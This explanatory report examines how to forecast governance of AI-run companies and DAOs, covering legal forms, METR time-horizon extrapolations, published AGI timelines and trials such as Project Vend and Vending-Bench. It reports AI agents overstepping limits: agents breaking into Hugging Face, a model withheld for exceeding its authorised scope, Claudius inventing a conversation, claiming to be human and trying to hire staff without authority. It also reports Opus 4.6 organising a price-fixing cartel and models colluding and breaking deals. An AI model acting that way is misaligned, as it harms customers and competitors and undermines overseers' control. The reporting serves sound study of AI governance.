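# Forecasting the governance of AI-run companies and DAOs over one to fifteen years

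## AI-run organisations and what a forecast about them must state

An online shop has one owner and no staff. Its manager is an AI agent, software that picks suppliers, sets prices, answers customers and pays bills.

The shop is an example of an AI-run organisation, which is a company or similar body in which AI systems make the day-to-day decisions, whatever role people keep as owners, directors or overseers. The idea predates the software that makes it plausible. In 2014 newspapers reported that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, had appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board, with a vote on investments. But the company-law scholar Möslein found in *Robots in the Boardroom* that Vital never became a director under Hong Kong law, that the human directors treated it as an observer, and that a collaborator of the firm admitted it was not really AI yet. A draft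 bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), goes further. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a legal form with exactly one owner and an AI agent as manager.

People are already forecasting who will control AI-run organisations, who will be liable for them and where governments will allow them. Readers can judge these forecasts only if they know which arrangement the forecaster means, because people use "AI-run" for anything from a dashboard with an inflated title to a company that nobody owns.

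### Degrees of AI control

In the least automated cases, an AI system advises and people decide. In Financial Express' *‘I built an AI CEO with 7 AI employees’*, the founder Manthan Jethwani describes a dashboard that scans his leads, invoices and team performance every morning and recommends what to do next. Seven specialist agents work under it. The software carries out a task only after he approves it, so this "AI CEO" is an adviser and the business is not AI-run.

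A company can also let AI handle daily management under a human board. Software buys, sells and schedules, while the directors set strategy and can take back any decision. Existing company law favours this arrangement. Möslein argues that directors may delegate a good deal to software, much as they do to employees, but must keep the core management decisions and supervise whatever they delegate. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that Delaware law requires directors to be natural persons.

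Without a board, only an owner remains, as in the online shop. The AIC would work this way, and its owner could itself be a company. Arbel and colleagues propose a similar "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs. An act would legally count as the A-corp's own only if it carried a secure digital certificate, which the owner would initially grant to an AI manager.

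At the far end, no person has control even in theory. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has devised a way to build such an organisation from a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form. As he explains on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), an LLC's owners can bind it to act on the output of software, but the software is not autonomous while they remain, because they can amend the agreement that binds the company. If the last owner leaves under conditions that do not dissolve the company, nobody is left to amend the agreement. At least one other scholar has argued that this method fails under the statutes. Even if it works, it removes only internal control, and a court could still freeze the company's bank account.

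These degrees describe who holds power in an organisation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead describes the relationship between a single agent and its user, who may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets a problem it cannot solve or needs sign-off on something consequential. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work.

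Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every step, while a weak one can have a lot on a narrow task. Someone must also decide to let AI run a company, so a trend in AI capability gives at best the earliest date at which AI could run one well. The same paper shows that there is little difference between approving an agent's actions and observing them. An agent that earns money once its user clicks "approve" carries much the same risk as one that earns money unaided, and a user who has stopped paying attention may click without reading.

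### LLCs, DAOs and smart contracts

An LLC is a legal entity separate from its owners, who are called members. It exists under the law of one US state, which also determines what members and managers owe for its debts (Dilendorf Law Firm, *Forming & Operating a Wyoming DAO LLC*, 2021). If a charger from the online shop burns down a customer's kitchen, the customer can claim against the shop's assets but normally not against the owner's savings. The other attraction of an LLC is that the people behind it can shape its internal structure far more freely than those behind a corporation or a traditional partnership (Bayern, 2016). Legal scholars writing for Technical.ly add that several US states do not require humans to oversee an LLC's operations.

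A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its rules and treasury in programs called smart contracts, which run on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Members usually vote with tokens. If someone proposes a payment and it gets enough votes, the smart contract sends the money. A DAO does not need a legal form, but some US states let it register as a kind of LLC. In Tennessee, members of a DAO registered this way get the same limited liability as members of an ordinary LLC, according to the National Law Review.

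A DAO may contain no AI, despite the word "autonomous" in its name. Its smart contracts carry out rules that people wrote earlier. A contract that releases a deposit when a parcel arrives will do so even if the parcel contains the wrong goods. In 2016, as Möslein recalls, a hacker drained a third of the money from an investment fund called The DAO; the fund's code had no way to detect that its members would object. An AI manager, by contrast, chooses among actions that nobody listed in advance, such as dropping a supplier or entering a new market. *Humans at the Helm* (Benedict, 2025) describes "AI DAOs" that combine the two, adding AI to smart contracts to automate governance and back-office work.

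Forecasters who miss this distinction can ask the wrong question. Bayern (2021) notes in *In the Company of Robots* that his technique for creating a company without members works with any software, however unintelligent. Someone who asks when "software will control a company" may therefore be asking about something a lawyer could attempt this month with a short script.

### Four questions about governance

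The essential questions in governing any of these organisations are who decides, who can override those decisions, who pays for harm and who checks. These can easily be four different parties.

A claim that an AI decides is incomplete unless it lists which decisions the AI makes, because decisions are made at different levels. The shop's AI may choose every supplier while the owner still decides what the business is for, how much money it holds and which AI manages it. Under the Delaware draft, the owner could even change the agent's training.

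Overriding a decision requires both the right and the means to do so. The shop's owner has the right to close it, but the software determines whether the owner can stop an agent that is placing bad orders overnight. Applicants to Delaware's proposed scheme would have to swear that they have the technical means to terminate their agent. Token holders in a DAO may have the right to intervene but still need days to complete a vote.

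Who pays depends on the legal form and on how much money the entity holds. A claim against a company with no assets is worth nothing, which is why the Delaware draft ties part of the owner's protection to keeping enough capital in the company. Before anyone pays, someone also has to trace the act to its source. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, consults agents from other firms, and ends up using a defence contractor's network. When the FBI calls three months later, some of those agents no longer exist and nobody claims the one that authorised the change.

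Checking means that somebody outside the AI, such as an auditor, a regulator or an owner who reads the logs, can see what it did. Benedict, a partner at the consultancy PwC Australia, which sells AI services, writes that regulators normally assume they can identify the decision-makers, hold them to account and reach them within some jurisdiction. He argues that autonomous organisations challenge all three assumptions. His argument is convincing for a DAO with anonymous members and servers in ten countries, but much less so for the online shop, which has a named owner and a registered address. A forecast that regulators will lose control therefore depends heavily on which kind of organisation becomes common.

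### Forecasts, scenarios and projections

A forecast gives the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. A projection extends a trend under an assumption. For example, if the length of the tasks AI agents can complete keeps doubling at its recent pace, they will manage month-long tasks by a given year. This projection becomes a forecast only when someone adds the probability that the trend will hold and the probability of the event if it does.

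A scenario is a connected story of how events could unfold. The FBI at the door is one. Benedict describes another, in which an AI trading firm with hidden owners holds large stakes in a dozen companies by noon and uses its inside knowledge to trade ahead of others. Neither story comes with a probability, and neither will be proved wrong if 2030 looks different. They are useful for showing where existing rules would fail. The danger is that added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. If a scenario needs four steps, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, its overall probability is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

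Some statements sound like forecasts but cannot be scored. In 2017 Dmitry Kaminskiy, the partner who created Vital, estimated that software would take over most duties in typical corporations within five to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest. It is unclear from the estimate which duties and corporations he meant, or whether a duty counts if a person still signs it off. Kaminskiy and a critic could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether he was right.

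### Turning a claim into a question

Two people can agree that "AI will run companies by 2035" and still expect completely different outcomes. The claim is already true on a loose reading, since Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* that the journalist Evan Ratliff has set up HurumoAI, a start-up with AI agents in almost every role. On a strict reading, it might mean that large listed firms have no human executives.

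To make it resolvable, a forecaster has to fix the event, the threshold, the date and the judge. One version would be:

> On 31 December 2035, will at least 100 registered companies, each with audited revenue above $1 million in its latest financial year, have an AI system that makes their purchasing, pricing and payment decisions without a person approving each one? A named panel of three company lawyers will decide by 30 June 2036 from public filings and audited accounts. If the evidence is insufficient, the answer is no.

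Every choice here changes the probability. A threshold of one company would be far easier to meet than 100. The revenue minimum excludes demonstrations and shell companies. The last sentence may matter most. Private companies rarely publish how they make decisions, so a default of "no" could produce that answer even if AI-run firms were common.

A forecast could instead count entries in a public register. The Delaware draft would require each company's name to contain "AIC" or the phrase it stands for, so anybody could do the counting. But the count would depend on the legislature as much as on the technology. If the bill dies, the count stays at zero, even if thousands of ordinary LLCs have handed their management to AI. A forecaster can reasonably choose either question, as long as nobody uses the answer to one as evidence about the other.

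### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A sensible forecast usually starts from how often similar things have happened. The similar cases form the reference class, and most disagreement is about which cases belong in it. The frequency within the class is the base rate. If 5 of 20 comparable company-law bills became law within two years (invented numbers), the forecast for the next one starts at 25%.

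Once the dates have passed, the forecasts can be marked. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and what happened: of the events to which a forecaster gave 70%, about 70% should occur. This takes dozens of forecasts to judge. The Brier score works on any number of them. It is the average squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

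Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Here is an example with three invented forecasts and invented outcomes.

| Event by the stated date | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US legislature receives a bill on AI-managed companies | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A US state enacts such a bill | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| An AI-managed company reports $10 million in revenue | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

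The gaps add up to 0.46, so the score is about 0.15. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A bolder forecaster who said 100%, 0% and 100% would have called two of the three events correctly but scored 0.33, worse than answering 50% every time, because the one confident miss adds a full point before averaging. Someone who gave each event a one-in-three chance would look perfectly calibrated, since one of the three happened, but would score 0.22. Calibration alone does not measure how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones.

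The score does little to separate good forecasts of unlikely events from slightly worse ones, and many questions about AI-run organisations concern unlikely events. If an event has a true chance of 5%, a forecaster who says 5% can expect a score of 0.0475, and one who says it will never happen can expect 0.05. Telling the two forecasters apart would take a very long run of such questions.

### The dates of the three horizons

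All forecast horizons here are measured from December 2026. The one-year horizon runs to December 2027, the three-to-seven-year horizon covers December 2029 to December 2033, and the seven-to-fifteen-year horizon covers December 2033 to December 2041. The example question about 2035 falls in the last one.

The chance that an event happens by a given date is different from the chance that it first happens between two dates. If an event has a 15% chance of happening by December 2029 and a 40% chance by December 2033, the chance that it first happens between those dates is 25%. The chance that an event happens by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later, so a forecaster who gives 40% for 2033 and 35% for 2041 has made a mistake.

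A question's wording must still make sense when the question resolves. A question for December 2027 can safely name a particular bill or product, but one for December 2041 is better off describing what the software does and who can stop it, because by then the AIC may have become a common legal form, been renamed or never got beyond a draft.

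## From capability trends to a date when AI could run an organisation

To estimate when software could run the online shop for a year, forecasters usually start from a trend in what AI models can do. They choose a measure of capability, fit a growth rate to past models and decide what level the job requires. Then they calculate when the trend will reach that level and estimate how wrong that date could be. Judging whether a test score predicts how well a model would run a business is much harder than doing this arithmetic.

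### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. A model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring. METR fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success, and uses it to find the task lengths at which that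 chance is 50% and 80%.

A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success, on average, across tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, and their success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople posting METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, a conclusion that METR itself rejects.

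The estimated growth rate depends on which years a forecaster includes. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January 2026 using a larger set of 228 tasks. The horizon of leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes.

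### Solving for the date

If growth is steady, one line gives the date:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current value)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the current value and the threshold. Suppose the threshold is one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow 125-fold from 16 hours to reach it, which takes 7.0 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 28 months from May 2026, until September 2028. The 80% horizon has to grow 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings.

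| Doubling time | Year-long tasks at 50% success | Year-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2028 | August 2028 |
| Four months | September 2028 | June 2029 |
| 196 days | February 2030 | May 2031 |

The middle row follows the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lowered Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time to 4 months and Lifland's to 4.5. The right-hand column is closer to what an owner would want, because a manager with an even chance of failing would be too unreliable.

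METR extended its plot in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

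A forecaster with a newer value only has to change two of the inputs. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months, it should reach about 54 hours in December 2026. A measurement well above or below that would move the dates in the middle row. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's capability index to infer that the best available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is below 54 hours, but Todd's figure is an extrapolation, so it is weak evidence of a slowdown.

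### Errors in the inputs

The 16-hour figure is a lower bound. METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable with the task suite it used in May, because few of the tasks are too hard for the newest models. The lengths of the hard tasks are also uncertain, because people had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR used estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the interval is so wide because the model nearly exhausted the benchmark. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months at four months per doubling.

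An error in the doubling time shifts the date more, because the formula multiplies it by seven. For the trend since 2023, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days, which puts the 50% date between May 2028 and June 2029. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's previous suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same period, compared with 131 for the current suite, although many of the tasks were the same.

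A doubling may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the fast growth in the recent fits. If so, the 89-day row is too optimistic.

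The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but AI could shorten it by speeding up AI research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the researchers' plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and their guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is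 confident only in ruling out faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to make a model) as the cause.

A small change in the pace matters a lot. Let each doubling take r times as long as the one before it. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

where D is the length of the first. With D at four months and r at 0.9, the seven doublings take 21 months and the date moves from September 2028 to about the start of February. With r at 1.1 it moves to late June 2029. The case of 0.9 has another odd property. The doublings add up to no more than 40 months however many there are, so on paper the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. Two forecasters can look at the same points, disagree slightly about r and reach completely different conclusions about the 2030s.

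METR defends the plain exponential on the grounds that it fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity in finite time. METR also sees no sign yet of the levelling-off that an S-shaped curve would show. These are sensible reasons to use the exponential for two or three doublings, but much weaker reasons to trust it for nine.

The date also depends on the choice of threshold, which no data can settle. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for fully automated coding from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to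 extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. A threshold for running a company is even less certain, because METR's tasks resemble coding more than they resemble running a company.

### What a year of business adds

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. A fair human comparison is a new hire or a freelancer with no background in the project. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. The owner of the online shop can therefore infer little about the horizon in purchasing from a 16-hour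 horizon in software.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. That puts their 50% horizon on this work somewhere around two or three hours, whereas METR had already measured at least 16 hours in May. Part of the difference arises because task length is based on how long people take, and OpenAI's researchers, who know their own projects, finish faster than METR's newcomers would. The agents' success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

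Naam, a critic of such extrapolations, finds that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, task length would have to double 12.9 times to reach a working year, which would take until early 2031 at four months per doubling. That is only about a year and a half later than the table's date for 80% success because, as Naam recognises, exponential growth closes even a thirtyfold gap quickly.

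His more serious objection is that the gap is growing. He argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success lengthened far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. OpenAI's own numbers look better at lower success rates. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they did better than that on tasks twice as long. If the mix of work stayed similar, the length they could manage at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if the tasks agents can sometimes complete are lengthening faster than the tasks they can complete reliably, and reliability matters more for a company that runs without staff.

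METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A rough guess is possible from the type of curve it fits:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ᵏ)

Here t is the task length, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 16 hours and success is 80% at 3 hours 6 minutes, k is about 0.84, and success reaches 99% only on tasks of about four minutes or less. This estimate extrapolates the curve a long way, but it shows that a long 50% horizon does not imply high reliability on routine work.

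Errors also accumulate. Suppose the shop's AI manager has a 99% chance of getting through a day without a serious mistake. If the days are independent, its chance of getting through a year of 250 working days without one is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. It would need 99.7% a day to have a 50% chance. Human managers often make mistakes too, but their firms survive because somebody notices the wrong order and sends it back. At the same 99% daily rate, an AI manager that repairs 95% of its serious mistakes before they do lasting damage has an 88% chance of avoiding such damage all year. A forecaster would learn more from the rate at which agents notice and repair their own errors than from another doubling of the horizon.

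It is also unclear whether running a shop for a year is a 2,000-hour task. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Answering customers is similar, but choosing winter stock, negotiating with a supplier and staying solvent depend on one another for months. If the longest connected piece of work in the shop took a person 40 hours, the 80% trend, doubling every four months, would reach it in about August 2027, nearly two years before the date for a full working year. This is probably the best argument that the 2,000-hour threshold is too high for a simple business, and trials with real shops can test it directly.

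No threshold in hours covers judgement, though. Companies train models for coding and maths partly by rewarding answers that a computer can check at once. A decision to enter a new market may take a year to prove right or wrong, so there is much less to train on. In METR's November tests, Newsroom America reports, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to stay hard to establish, which leaves forecasters with no doubling time to put into the formula. When METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 before its September release, it used a handful of difficult tasks, including one on conceptual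 arguments.

A manager also needs memory and resistance to manipulation. The shop's AI must remember in November why it dropped a supplier in March, whereas each METR task starts with no memory of earlier ones. And a model with a very long time horizon on software tasks could still be fooled by a customer who invents a refund policy to get free goods.

### From a capable model to a working manager

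A shop's owner cannot use a model capable of running the shop until a laboratory releases it. In 2026 the laboratories held models back several times. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for deployment, a late stage of training, for two weeks. Anthropic wrote that month that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported a broader pause in training OpenAI's latest models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

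The last case is the most relevant to AI-run organisations. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it might exceed its instructions, not because it lacked ability. An owner who gives software control of the company's bank account has the same worry, and a time horizon does not measure how likely a model is to exceed its instructions.

These delays were short, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi found the model brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. A delay of a month or two can decide a forecast for December 2027 but hardly affects one for 2033. A long, coordinated slowdown would affect the later forecast too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*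 lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the proposal's supporters, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump among its opponents.

Outsiders also learn about new capabilities late. METR's tracker covers public models, but when METR reported in November 2026, Anthropic had still not released three models it had finished training between July and October. The most capable models are therefore somewhat ahead of the published trend, while use in ordinary companies is behind it. Forecasters need to estimate separately how long a new capability takes to come into use. The first part of that delay is the wait for release, and the 2026 pauses between training and release suggest that it still lasts months.

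### Published timelines and why they disagree

The AI Futures Project has brought its forecasts forward fastest. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was mid-2028, down from late 2029. He and his colleagues define this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. All of the forecasters now think this is likely in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

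Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. They read it as showing that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which had less than a 4% chance in even their most aggressive model. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These methods share much of the same evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it seems. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees that the forecast should move earlier but puts the chance for 2027 below 50%.

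The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, a median year of 2050. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until around 2057.

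The forecasting platform Metaculus hosts forecasts of when two other events will happen. The first is the arrival of "weakly general AI", which has to pass a set of tests that includes an exam and a video game. The second is the arrival of the "first general AI system", which must also pass a long adversarial conversation test and assemble a model car from instructions. In July 2026, the dates on the platform's list of questions were August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second. Neither forecast is conditional on development continuing without a slowdown.

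| Forecast | Event | Condition | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated coder | None stated | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | During 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | None | October 2032 |
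| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, by majority view of the panel | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |

The forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently. A system can replace programmers long before it outperforms good lawyers, teachers and accountants at nearly everything they do at a desk. But forecasts for similar milestones also differ. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will reach its white-collar milestone before 2028. That milestone is about as demanding as the panel's definition of AGI, yet the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

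The two groups expect different rates of progress. The panel also forecast when METR's 80% horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, would reach eight hours, and the median expert said 2030. Even at 196 days a doubling, the slowest rate in the table of dates, it would reach eight hours in August 2027, so the median expert expected a sharp slowdown. Early evidence points against one, since Mythos reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, close to the experts' median of 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

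The main disagreement is over whether advances in AI will speed up further AI research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect each better model to speed up work on the next, so that a system that automates research soon produces one that can do everything else. People who expect later dates can accept the recent trend and still think that slow experiments, scarce training data for judgement or the messiness of real work will slow progress. The panel also answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and some members may have changed their minds since.

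None of these milestones marks when an AI could run the online shop. The AGI dates are probably too late for a small, simple business, because the shop competes with ordinary shopkeepers and its AI doesn't have to beat the top tenth of every profession. The dates for automated coders and researchers could be too early or too late, because they concern work that a computer can check far more easily than a year of trading. A system that replaces Anthropic's researchers might still lose money on refunds, for example.

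## What trials of AI-run shops, companies and DAOs have found

AI agents have already run a few small businesses with real customers, so forecasters have more than coding tests to go on. Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that gives AI models vending machines, shops and cafés to manage and records what goes wrong. There is less evidence on DAOs, and it comes mostly from simulations in which a model votes on old proposals.

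### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without the agent knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

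The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Employees talked it into giving discounts and free goods. When one of them objected that a 25% staff discount made little sense because nearly every customer was staff, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Around the end of March, it made up a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, claimed to be a person in a blue blazer and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

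Anthropic then moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, a permanent view of what each item had cost and a way to collect payment before ordering, and required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A person still checked every purchase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even as the business spread to New York and London. Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes. Because the model, tools and instructions all changed together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from a better model.

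A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and may have made things worse. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. They ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. A company that uses one copy of a model to supervise another is therefore less well protected than its formal structure suggests.

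Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to employ people. After an employee made an unsupported claim about a vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to undo this.

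Reporters at the Wall Street Journal then tested the agents in their own newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the business started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and failed.

These trials were very small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines, six models and a little over $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 per machine.

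### A simulated year of trading

Real shops are slow and differ from one another, which makes it hard to compare models, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the current version, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and trades for a simulated year. Its score is its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version added dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

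The scores below are averages over five or six runs. They come from Futurism and from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Score published by | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
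| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |

The best model's gain over its starting money doubled in seven months, from about $7,500 to about $15,000. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, so GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. If the gain kept doubling every seven months, it would reach that level in about 14 months, or late 2027.

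That date is unreliable because it rests on two data points and an estimate of human performance. Anthropic's models also don't show the same trend. Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937, Opus 5 did about the same and Opus 5.5 did worse. The leaderboard gives a margin of about $1,200 either way for Opus 4.7 and $2,100 for Opus 5, so the small difference between these two may be noise.

The models also made some of their money through conduct that would get a real shopkeeper into trouble. When several models run vending machines at the same location, each can undercut the others or make deals with them. Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel, raised the price of bottled water to $3 and sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest in which the models could email one another under pseudonyms.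 In that contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

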